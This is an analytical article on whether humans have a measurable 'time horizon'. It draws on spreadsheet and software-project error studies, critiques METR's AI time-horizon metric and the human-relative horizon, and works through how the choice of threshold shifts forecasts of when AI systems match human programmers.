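Errors are also common in spreadsheets that organisations use. Panko lists audits of 85 workbooks, each taking several days, which found errors in 94% of them. Auditors reported the share of wrong cells for three of the workbooks, and it ranged from 1.2% to 2.5%. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an earlier count by Panko, which gave 5.2% across 43 workbooks.

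The figures depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors check. An earlier Panko review, *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), covered 367 audited workbooks, only 24% of which had known errors, but the better recent audits found errors in at least 86%. One later audit, which averaged just over three hours per workbook, found errors in 0.9% of cells.

Even a low error rate per cell makes at least one error very likely across many cells. If each cell independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that n cells are all correct is 0.961^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. This is the constant-hazard model with cells in place of minutes, and the chance that every cell is correct falls to 50% at about 17 cells.

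Checking changes the result a great deal. In an experiment by Panko, people inspecting a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the errors, and teams of three found 83%. The table assumes that the builder corrects every error the inspectors find without adding new ones.

| | Wrong cells left | At least one error in 25 cells | At least one error in 100 cells | Size with an even chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
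| No checking | 3.9% | 63% | 98% | 17 cells |
| One inspector | 1.4% | 30% | 77% | 48 cells |
| Team of three | 0.7% | 15% | 49% | 104 cells |

The people building the spreadsheet make errors at the same rate in all three rows, but a team check multiplies the 50% point by six. A second round of checking would probably help less, because inspectors tend to miss the same errors. In a study of experienced developers that Panko describes, fewer than one in ten participants found the three hardest of 14 errors.

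The calculation probably overstates how often spreadsheets contain errors, because mistakes are not independent. Copying a formula often spreads one mistake to other cells. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* reports an audit of 50 workbooks in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If mistakes spread that far in Panko's data, 100 cells would contain about 0.4 separate mistakes, and the chance of at least one would be about a third. The laboratory results in Panko's earlier review are also below the prediction. Errors were found in 51% of spreadsheets, most of which had 25 to 50 cells, and a 3.9% error rate per cell predicts 63% to 86% for that size.

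The open question about METR's human curve was whether people recover from their mistakes. Panko describes a relevant 1984 study in which Allwood observed people solving statistics problems. They caught many of their errors by pausing to check recent work, even when nothing had seemed wrong, but they never suspected many others. Comparable evidence from workplaces is missing. According to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, nobody had studied spreadsheet building in the field closely enough to see errors happen, and the relevance of laboratory results to that work is "questionable".

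Checking also takes time. Across 84 software projects in Panko's review, testing used between 27% and 34% of development resources, and the staff of every project thought that was too little testing. METR's baseliners worked alone and could earn a bonus for speed, so they had a reason to check less than they would in a job where they would have to deal with their mistakes later.

A spreadsheet with a wrong cell can still be useful, though. Organisations were using the workbooks in which auditors found errors, and some of those errors may have made little difference to any decision. People fail almost every large spreadsheet if every cell must be right, but they succeed far more often if it only has to be useful. That second success rate can't be calculated from the error counts.

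### Software projects of different sizes

Software projects last long enough to test months or years of work, but they test teams rather than individuals. The Standish Group, a research firm, has published project outcomes since 1994. Project manager Jorge Dominguez reports that in its 2009 results, 32% of projects succeeded, 44% were late, over budget or short of features, and 24% failed, meaning they were cancelled or never used. The success rate was 16% in 1994 and 35% in 2006.

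These categories don't match pass and fail on a benchmark task. A project that delivers everything two months late counts as one of the 44%, whereas a baseliner who takes longer than others but reaches the target score still succeeds. The completion rate in 2009 was between 32% and 76%, depending on how many of the 44% did all the required work. Dominguez also notes that Standish's measure leaves out quality, risk and customer satisfaction, though he accepts that Standish can choose what to measure.

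In the Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015), 59% of large projects from 2011 to 2015 returned low or very low value, compared with 20% of small ones. These figures measure value, not completion, and a team can finish a project that turns out to be worth little. Project size also doesn't show how long one person's task is, because a large project may employ more people instead of lasting longer.

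Some project cancellations were sensible. Standish Group (1999) credited part of an improvement in project results to companies that ended troubled projects quickly, before they became late and over budget. Like a baseliner who drops a long task for a more promising one, a company that does this has not shown that the work was impossible.

The requirements of long projects also change during the work. Jones estimates in *Preventing Software Failure* that software requirements change by about 1% a month, so almost a third of the features in a three-year project may have been added after it began. He saw one three-year project deliver a product that exceeded its initial requirements by about 289%. A team that misses its first deadline may have done far more work than it agreed to, while a baseliner's task stays the same throughout.

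Management is another source of failure that a solo task doesn't have. In *Software Project Management Practices*, Jones compared about 250 large projects from 1995 to 2004 and found six common problems that separated those that ran late, went over budget or were cancelled from those that met their estimates.

Even without bad management, a project's success rate can be far below that of the people working on it. Suppose ten people each have a 90% chance of finishing their part of a project, and nobody can step in for anyone else. All ten parts get done only 35% of the time. In a real team, a colleague can take over a part that someone is failing to finish, so the same 35% could also come from less reliable people.

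## At what task length do people still beat AI systems?

On METR's tasks, human baseliners were more reliable than GPT-5 only when a task took longer than about four and a half hours. They were not more reliable than Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, at any task length tested. Both results depend on the baseliners' recorded success rate, which METR considers too low. On the fitted human curve, people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could complete half of them, they would have been more reliable than Claude Opus 4.5 at all task lengths above 36 minutes.

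These figures come from *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post apparently from January 2026. The post estimates the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to the human success rate, rather than to 50%. This length is the human-relative horizon. People are more reliable than the AI system on longer tasks and less reliable on shorter ones.

Richard Ngo suggested a related idea in 2023. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, AI systems could be rated by how long people need to match them. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours for the task. In 2025, the post's author shared a draft with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo later posted a short note about a similar crossover point.

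### Where the two curves cross

METR's formula gives people and AI systems a success curve each, with a 50% horizon h and a slope β. With A for the AI system and H for humans, the two chances of success are equal at the length t* where

β_A(ln h_A − ln t*) = β_H(ln h_H − ln t*)

Solving for t* gives

ln t* = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H)/(β_A − β_H)

The post gives a time horizon of 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for GPT-5. Its slopes, converted from doublings of task length to natural logarithms, are 0.56 for people and 0.84 for GPT-5.

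- For GPT-5, 0.84 × ln 2.28 is 0.694.
- For people, 0.56 × ln 1.63 is 0.275.
- The difference, 0.419, divided by the difference in slopes, 0.28, is 1.496.
- The crossing is therefore at e^1.496, or about 4.5 hours.

The post gives 269 minutes, which is the same to within about a minute. At that length, the curves for people and GPT-5 both give a success rate of 36%. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks, and people do better on longer ones because their curve is flatter.

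An AI system with a shorter horizon than people can still beat them on very short tasks. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, and Hilton put its slope at 0.74. With these values, the formula predicts that o1 and people succeed equally often on tasks of about 2 minutes. This figure is rough because METR had few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, but people clearly outperformed o1 on most of the suite.

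### Why a small change in slope matters so much

The formula divides by the difference between the human and AI slopes, so as the AI slope gets close to the human one, the crossing moves to extremely long tasks. In the table, GPT-5's horizon stays at 137 minutes and only its slope changes, starting with its actual slope in the first row.

| AI slope | AI failures on one-minute tasks | Crossing with the human curve | Success rate at the crossing |
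|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.6% | 4.5 hours | 36% |
| 0.70 | 3.1% | 8.7 hours | 28% |
| 0.60 | 5.0% | 250 hours | 6% |
| 0.58 | 5.4% | 27,000 hours | 0.4% |
| 0.57 | 5.7% | 320 million hours | 0.002% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | None | – |

Changing the slope from 0.58 to 0.57 makes the task length at the crossing about 12,000 times longer. No study of a few hundred tasks can measure slopes that precisely.

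Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years of continuous work, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the month before, had a horizon of 440 minutes. Claude's slope per doubling was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people. Recalculating from these rounded slopes and METR's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude gives about 240 billion minutes. A Claude slope of 0.41 would give about 260 million minutes, and at 0.38, the same as for people, the curves would never cross.

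The author warns against reading much into the 444 billion figure, since both curves are close to zero at such lengths. On the human curve, people would complete roughly four or five in a million tasks that long. But the figure does mean that the fitted curve for Claude lies above the human one at every length for which METR has tasks.

The table's second column shows another problem. With the horizon fixed, a system that fails more easy tasks gets a flatter curve, so it appears to beat people at greater lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than earlier models on short tasks. Its curve implies that it fails about 3.7% of one-minute tasks, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5. One commenter suspected that failures on tasks well below Claude's horizon explained the huge figure. They probably contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also had a much longer 50% horizon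 than GPT-5. According to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's March note, METR's curve is sensitive to results on very easy tasks and tends to come out too flat.

The slopes have also changed since the post. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR's move to its larger suite on 29 January 2026 lengthened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. A penalty on the slope flattens the fitted curve, and even a small error in it could determine whether Claude's curve meets the human one.

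### Doubling every 1.9 months

The author found that the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months for systems up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 on the human-relative measure and in November 2030 on METR's.

Most of this difference follows from the formula. If the slopes stay the same, each doubling of an AI system's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing by 2^(β_A/(β_A − β_H)). For GPT-5 the exponent is 0.84/0.28, or 3, so doubling its 50% horizon would double the crossing three times. A 6.8-month doubling time for the 50% horizon therefore becomes about 2.3 months for the crossing, with no speedup in AI progress. Flatter AI curves could account for the rest. The faster trend is mainly the old trend measured against a slowly falling human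 curve, so it is little independent evidence of acceleration.

The 6.8-month doubling time is also an average over several years. When METR released the larger suite, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months.

### When would AI systems lead at every length?

On an exponential trend, the crossing stays finite, so AI systems never beat people at every task length. The author therefore also fitted a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date, because the crossing can become infinite. This happens once an AI system's slope is as flat as the human slope, provided the system is also ahead on short tasks. METR's 50% horizon would become infinite only if success stopped falling with task length altogether, which the author thinks is unrealistic.

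The hyperbola fitted the human-relative horizons much better than the exponential, with an Akaike weight of 0.99 against 0.01. Akaike weights measure the relative support for each model after allowing for the number of parameters. For the 50% horizon, the weights were 0.45 for the hyperbola and 0.55 for the exponential. The fit leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that the result depends on which of the few data points are included. Moss argues more broadly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 50% horizons fit several growth paths about equally well. The human-relative horizons are calculated from the same data, using a division that magnifies noise.

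The hyperbola gives a date for each of three assumptions about how often people succeed. The first uses the measured curve, with 22% success at 16 hours. The other two raise that rate to 50% and 80%, to allow for better-motivated baseliners, and keep success on one-minute tasks at 93%.

| Human success at 16 hours | Human 50% horizon | Projected date for AI to lead at every length | Crossing for Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossing for Claude Opus 4.6 |
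|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 1.6 hours | 2 September 2026 | 7.4 billion hours | About 60 billion hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 28 December 2026 | 36 minutes | About 8 hours |
| 80% | 57,000 hours | 16 April 2027 | About 6 minutes | About 28 minutes |

The dates and the first two crossings for Claude Opus 4.5 are the author's. The other figures follow from the same formulas. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 use METR's 12-hour horizon and the slope of 0.61 implied by Zhao's estimates. They are only approximate because they combine results from METR's newer suite with a human curve from the older one.

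Judged by the measured human curve, the September date was, if anything, too late. By the author's account, Claude Opus 4.5 had "effectively caught up" with the baseliners about eight months before that. Claude Opus 4.6's curve is still slightly steeper than the human one, so the two technically cross, but at a task length no one could ever test.

The December date looks much less secure. If people completed half of all 16-hour tasks, the human slope would be 0.37, and an AI system would need a curve that flat to lead at every length. The slope fell from 0.84 for GPT-5 to 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, but part of that drop probably comes from errors in task length. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, would cross this stronger human curve at 16 hours or more, which is still a long way from leading at every length.

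The author also projected the dates by extending the trend in AI slopes until it met the human slope. This gave about 2029, with wide margins of error, instead of 2026 or 2027. The author trusted this method less because the slopes are so noisy (the trend explains about 30% of their variation). A commenter also argued that the slopes are noisy, using METR's 50% and 80% horizons, whose ratio determines the slope. The ratios imply slopes of about 0.81 for GPT-4, 0.73 for o1, 0.94 for o3 and 0.84 for GPT-5, which do not decline steadily. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant among OpenAI's models, but not across all companies until Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

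Evidence from AI companies doesn't suggest that AI systems had overtaken their engineers at every task length by autumn 2026. METR spent August to October at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people there said that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

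Neither finding directly contradicts the post, because the post's claim is about METR's tasks and contractors. By the author's principle, we would also need to know how often OpenAI's engineers succeed at the same internal tasks before deciding who is ahead. But the findings are evidence against treating the September date as the date when AI surpassed skilled professionals, which the author also rejects.

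### Should AI systems have to match people or reach 50%?

The best argument for the human-relative horizon is that "human level" has no clear meaning on METR's scale. Forecasters who use METR's trend have to choose which horizon counts as human level, and the author notes that *AI 2027* uses a wide range of horizons. If the human curve's estimate of a 3% success rate on tasks that take a full calendar month is anywhere near right, a 50% standard holds AI systems to a much higher success rate than people achieve.

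Both the 3% and the 22% at 16 hours are extrapolations, though, because baseliners' pay stopped at eight hours. METR's 50% horizon for the strongest AI systems also relies on extrapolation, but of only one curve, while the human-relative horizon depends on the small gap between two extrapolated curves.

METR itself would object that many baseliners left long tasks for better-paid ones. The author accepts this and addresses it with the two stronger baselines. The author considers the dates robust, because raising human success at 16 hours from 22% to 50% delays the AI lead by less than four months. The crossing for a given system is not robust. The same change moves it from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A hyperbola rises so steeply near its end date that even huge differences in the crossing become small differences in the date, so the stability of the dates is little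 evidence of how well we know who is ahead today.

The assumptions also become odd with the 80% baseline. On this curve, a person who completes 80% of 16-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of 57,000 hours, or about 28 working years, but would still fail 7% of one-minute tasks. Motivated specialists would presumably fail far fewer. If the baseline had higher success rates on short tasks as well as long ones, people would also beat AI systems on more of the short tasks.

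Uncertainty about a single AI system is just as large. Under the 50% baseline, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon puts its crossing anywhere from 49 minutes to about 600 hours, even if the slope is known exactly. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The choice of tasks also matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks shortens Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. That would move the crossing from 8 hours to about 2.

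The shorter crossings, at 6 and 28 minutes, fall in the range where Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes with task length, so straight-line fits could easily put them at the wrong length.

### Task lengths that come from the same people

The author concedes that the human-relative horizon does nothing to correct METR's task lengths, which come only from the baseliners who succeeded.

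Some errors in those lengths would not change which tasks people do better than AI systems. If every task really took people 1.5 times as long as recorded, both curves would shift by that factor, and only the crossing's value in hours would change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts lengthens AI horizons by 28 to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to GPT-5's crossing of 4.5 hours, that factor gives a range of about 2 to 10 hours.

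Errors that affect people and AI systems differently are more serious. For example, the baseliners' time limit lowers human success but not AI success, which biases the comparison in favor of AI.

An error in the opposite direction is also possible. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, though the published data can't confirm or rule this out. If so, the human results on long tasks come from better engineers than the results on short tasks. The human curve would then be flatter than any one group's and would overstate how well a typical baseliner does on long tasks.

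People and AI systems could also be compared without the time scale, by having both attempt the same tasks and counting who succeeds more often on each. METR's update of November 2026 includes some tasks in which length has little to do with the outcome. According to Newsroom America, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. On work like this, people may be ahead even when the task is short.

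## Does "a human-level horizon" mean anything when people define the scale?

"A human-level horizon" has a clear meaning when one group of people sets the task lengths and a different solver, human or AI, attempts the tasks under a stated time limit. The horizon then measures the solver's ability relative to that group. When the same people do both, the result mostly reflects how long they could work and when they gave up.

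There are four common answers to the question of what horizon people have, and each depends on an assumption.

| Answer | Assumption | Human 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has x hours has an x-hour horizon | Everyone would finish every task eventually | The same as the time limit |
| People have no horizon | Time is unlimited, and people attempt only work they are qualified for | None |
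| People have a finite horizon | Some long tasks are too hard for most people, however long they work | Finite, even without a time limit |
| The question makes no sense | A scale that consists of human time can't also measure people | Undefined |

### When a horizon exists

Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen define a horizon precisely enough to test these answers. For a stated set of tasks, a solver's success curve, p(t), is its average chance of success on tasks of length t. Its horizon at success rate q is the length at which the curve equals q, written p⁻¹(q), so the 50% horizon is p⁻¹(0.5). They wrote the definition for AI systems, but it works equally well for a group of people.

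The definition assumes that the success rate always falls as tasks get longer, so that each rate corresponds to only one length. The success rate must also fall to the level chosen for the horizon. If people complete 99% of one-minute tasks, and their success rate falls towards 70% on longer tasks but never below it, they have an 80% horizon but no 50% horizon.

A group that completes 95% of tasks at every length has no 50% horizon either. METR's formula can still produce one, because measured success rates vary slightly with task length. If the group completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 94% of 16-hour tasks, the fitted horizon is about 2 × 10¹⁸ hours, or 20,000 times the age of the universe. If it completes 93% of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon is about 8 billion hours. A horizon fitted to a nearly flat curve is meaningless, because a one-percentage-point difference in success rate can change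 it by a factor of about 300 million.

### Is the human horizon just the time limit?

Kwa and colleagues call it "one natural interpretation" that a person who has x hours has an x-hour horizon. The definition shows when this is true. Assume, as in the earlier worked example, that completion times are log-normal with a spread of s and that everyone would finish eventually. If people have x hours for every task, their success curve is

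p(t) = Φ((ln x − ln t)/s)

This curve always falls and passes through every success rate between 0 and 1, so people have a horizon at each of them:

p⁻¹(q) = x × exp(−s × z)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area to its left. For q = 0.5, z is zero and the horizon is x, whatever the spread. If METR timed novices and specialists each on their own work, both groups would get an eight-hour horizon from an eight-hour limit, so the 50% horizon contains no information about their ability.

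Horizons at other success rates contain a little information. With a spread of 0.7 and an eight-hour limit, the 80% horizon is 4.4 hours and the 20% horizon is 14.4 hours. The ratio between them shows how much people differ in speed, but not how fast they are.

The result also depends on using the same time limit for every task. Suppose people instead get twice the typical time for each task, so that a one-hour task has a two-hour limit and an eight-hour task has a 16-hour limit. About 84% of people then finish at every length, so they have no 50% horizon. If the limit equals the typical time, half finish at every length, so every length is a 50% horizon. People's abilities are the same in all these cases.

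Many workplaces allow more time for longer tasks, and employers rarely demand a month-long project by the end of the day. If METR had scaled its eight-hour pay limit with task length, the human success curve would have been flatter, and the 50% horizon could have been much longer.

### Do people have an infinite horizon?

As the time limit in the formula grows, success approaches 100% at every task length, and people no longer have a horizon. The claim that people have no horizon is therefore the x-hour answer without a time limit, and both depend on the assumption that everyone would eventually finish.

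That assumption is much more plausible if people attempt only tasks they are qualified for. A version of it must hold for METR's task suite, because at least one person completed each task, though many of those attempts came from METR's own staff or followed looser rules and don't count as baselines. If the human score on each task were that of the best person to try it, people would succeed 100% of the time at every length, but that result would follow from how METR chose the tasks and wouldn't describe any one person.

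Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any intellectual work people can. They argue that if AGI completes every task that expert humans can complete, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon "will necessarily be infinite". But their baseliners succeeded on fewer than half of the long tasks, so they don't meet that condition. An AI system with the baseliners' success rate at every task length would have a horizon of an hour and a half. Whether a human-level system has an infinite horizon therefore depends on whether "human-level" means as good as the best person for each task or as good as a typical contractor.

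No horizon on METR's scale can be infinite, because each task's length comes from the time someone took to finish it or a researcher's estimate of how long it would take. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, so nobody could time one person on a longer task. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so if a solver completed all of them, the data could not show how far beyond 30 hours its horizon extended. Jaques's levels of work reached 50 years and more only because he never required anyone to finish the work.

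In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo suggests that task length might stop mattering beyond about a year. He argues that projects that take people much longer than that, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. If so, someone who could reliably do any one-year task could do nearly anything. One reader objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes more than a year and can't be split up in this way. This is a good objection, because the later stages of such training depend on the earlier ones.

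### Are some long tasks beyond most people?

People would have a finite horizon even with unlimited time if longer tasks were also harder. The measured human curve does fall as tasks get longer, and in Hilton's hardest-step model this happens because a longer task is more likely to contain a step the person can't do. Ngo also thinks staying coherent over a long period is very difficult and that people still struggle with it.

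The time limit and the difficulty of long tasks can both affect the same curve. In the following made-up example, people vary in speed as before, but only some could ever finish a given task. Two thirds could finish a 12-hour task, half could finish a 24-hour task, and a third could finish a 48-hour task. Each task's length is the typical time it takes the people who can finish it.

| Time limit | 50% horizon if everyone would finish eventually | 50% horizon if only half could ever finish a 24-hour task |
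|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 18 hours |
| 167 hours | 167 hours | 24 hours |
| None | None | 24 hours |

The two assumptions give almost the same horizon under a two-hour limit, but under a limit of a working month one horizon is seven times the other. In the last column, the horizon stops growing at 24 hours, the only figure in the table that measures what people can do rather than how much time they have.

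METR's data can't show whether such a ceiling exists. An eight-hour limit gives a horizon of 8 hours under one assumption and 6.3 hours under the other, and that gap is much smaller than the errors in METR's task lengths. The measured horizon of an hour and a half is far below both, but it would be lowered whether people couldn't do the tasks or quit early for better-paid ones.

The ceiling would also depend on which tasks are in the set. A set of long but routine tasks might have no ceiling, while a set of research problems might have one of a few days.

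### Is a human horizon circular?

The charge of circularity is that human time can't measure humans, just as a metre rule can't show whether a metre is long. Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests, offers a way to check this, because it also uses people's results to rate both the questions and the people. A common version of its formula is

p = σ((η − α) × β)

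where η is the student's ability, α is the difficulty of the question, and β is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Statisticians estimate all three from the same answers. This isn't circular, because the answers show which questions are harder than others and which students are better than others.

The students' answers don't determine where the scale starts, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Statisticians therefore have to choose a zero point, and many set the average student's ability to zero. The average student's score then reflects that choice and doesn't measure how good the students are.

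METR's formula has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. Each solver, rather than each question, has its own slope. Task lengths are fixed in advance, so an AI system's results can't affect them and its horizon isn't circular.

The human figure isn't entirely circular either. METR calculated task lengths from how fast successful people worked, and the human horizon from how often people succeeded in the same attempts, so the result could surprise METR. The time limit, people's decisions to quit and the share of people who couldn't do the task connect these two measures. A human horizon measured this way therefore reflects all three, and only the last is about ability.

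### One group sets the lengths and another attempts the tasks

The horizon measures ability when one group of people sets the task lengths and another attempts the tasks. If the second group works r times as fast as the first and has x hours for each task, its horizon is r × x hours.

METR's test on its own code shows how large r can be. Repository maintainers were about 16 times as fast as outside baseliners on the three issues that both groups solved. On tasks like these, maintainers with half an hour would have an eight-hour horizon if baseliners set the task lengths, while baseliners with eight hours would have a half-hour horizon if maintainers set them. Both horizons follow from the same speed ratio, which is rough because it comes from three small issues, one of which was slightly different for the baseliners.

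Witkin, who objects to METR's small sample of baseliners, adds that a better sample might not change all task lengths by the same factor, because specialists can't do a ten-second task much faster than other engineers but might do a ten-hour task several times faster. A scale based on specialists' times would then shorten long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, and AI horizons would grow more slowly on it. He has no data on the size of this effect, but METR's maintainers show that it could be large.

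The solver and the people who set the lengths must also find roughly the same tasks hard. METR's maintainers took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten Python files, but AI systems from 2024 failed to do it in about 30 attempts, though they reliably fixed a missing folder, another five-minute issue. The AI systems struggled with the amount of context in a real codebase, while baseliners struggled with unfamiliar tools that the AI systems knew well. One difficulty number per task can't describe both kinds of solver well when they fail for different reasons.

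Fithian's model estimates task difficulty from AI results and then converts it into human time. Adding METR's baseliners to the model as if they were another AI system would mean that their horizon no longer depended only on success rates and task lengths from the same people. But the model gives every solver the same slope, so a solver that is better at one task length is better at all of them. People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than those of AI systems, and the two curves can cross. A single ability score would therefore overstate people's success on short tasks and understate it on long ones.

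Fithian also cites an older scale that avoids the problem, the Lexile Framework. It puts readers and texts on one scale and rates a text by features such as sentence length and how common its words are, so readers aren't measured against their own reading times. No one has found a comparable way to rate the difficulty of a software task without asking people to do it.

### Comparing AI with experts who have a fixed time

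Ngo's framework doesn't need a human horizon. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. For example, a one-minute AGI would beat experts who have one minute to answer questions about a short text. A one-day AGI would beat experts who have a day to review scientific papers or develop an app, and a one-month AGI would beat those who have a month to found a startup or make scientific discoveries.

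This comparison still works if human success falls as tasks get longer, because the experts' results set the standard at each value of t. On METR's fitted curve, people complete about 30% of eight-hour tasks. An AI system that completed 40% of them would outperform people at that length, even though its 50% horizon would be shorter than eight hours.

The time limit t applies only to the people. When a reader said it would be cheating to limit the experts to one second, Ngo replied that the point was to compare what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. He expects that a system that can do a task at all will nearly always be able to do it cheaply.

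The same reader asked what the experts may know before the clock starts. A leading string theorist can give one-second answers that took decades to prepare for, and the reader could immediately answer questions about a new kind of laser sensor after spending a month or two working out its principles. Ngo replied that working out those principles is a one-month task, and that it is unfair to treat later questions about them as one-second questions. On this view, METR's maintainers didn't really solve their issues in five minutes, because they had already spent far longer learning the codebase. The baseliners' longer times included some of that learning.

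Ngo also extends the definition to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and he thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

The framework is much harder to apply than METR's. It covers most cognitive tasks, so someone would have to define that set, then find experts in every field and time them at each value of t. Kwa and colleagues point out that their forecasts are about a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. A one-hour horizon means a 50% success rate on one kind of task, while a one-hour AGI would beat most experts at most kinds. This difference helps explain why AI systems with one-hour horizons haven't taken over most one-hour tasks, a puzzle Ho raised for Epoch AI.

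### Thresholds in forecasts

Forecasters who use METR's trend to predict when AI will match human programmers have to choose a horizon that counts as matching them. The measured human horizon of an hour and a half doesn't help them choose, because AI systems passed it in April 2025 and companies still employ software engineers.

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly because of Ngo's description of what a one-month AGI could do. They also reasoned that new employees often start being useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job the way they do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also treats one month as the point at which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially.

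The AI Futures Project uses longer horizons. Its forecasts concern the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't mention a human horizon, and the project uses horizons only to estimate when that point will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used time horizons to set the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder would require.

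In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, cut the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The table shows how much such choices matter if AI systems start from a 12-hour horizon (METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6) that keeps doubling at a steady rate. The table uses two doubling rates, METR's estimates for the period since 2023 and for 2019 to 2025.

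| Threshold | Working hours | Time to reach it, doubling every 131 days | Time to reach it, doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 16 months | 26 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 32 months | 50 months |
| Three years | 6,000 | 39 months | 61 months |

Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by about seven months on the faster trend. His median date for the Automated Coder moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the update lists other reasons, including the switch to METR's newer task suite. Requiring three years instead of one month delays the date by almost two years on the faster trend and almost three on the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add another 9 to 11 months on the faster trend, because 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter.

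These differences have a small effect compared with the speed of the trend. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving a system's horizon delays the date when systems reach a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while halving the speed of the trend delays it by 4.8 years.

### Does a general AI have an infinite horizon?

Whether the human horizon is finite or infinite matters most for the shape of the trend. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that there is "a good argument" that a general AI would have an infinite horizon, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An exponential trend never reaches infinity. If people have a finite horizon, though, AI systems can match them on an ordinary exponential trend.

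*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, an online critique of the AI Futures model, describes the intuition behind the project's version of the argument. AI will eventually have better than zero accuracy on every task that people can complete, and that accuracy will probably be above 80%, which gives an infinite 80% horizon. The baseliners' results on long tasks show that the weak step is the one from "better than zero" to "above 80%".

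In the AI Futures model, a parameter called d sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. When d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the trend is exponential. When d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and the horizon reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 92% as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings takes 131/(1 − 0.92) days, or about four and a half years. The model applies d to research effort, not directly to days, but the principle is the same.

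Small changes in d can shift the forecasts by years. According to the critique, raising it from 0.92 to 1 with the model's default settings delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa notes that d alone can put the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it. The infinite-horizon argument is a reason to expect d to fall below 1 eventually, but it doesn't establish when or by how much.

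### Months of work with other people

Thresholds of a month or more also assume that one solver working alone is the right comparison, although people usually do projects of that length with colleagues. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project without help or would need the feedback that a manager gives a human employee. METR has no tasks in which the solver exchanges messages with a person over time, so he concludes that "there is no right answer".

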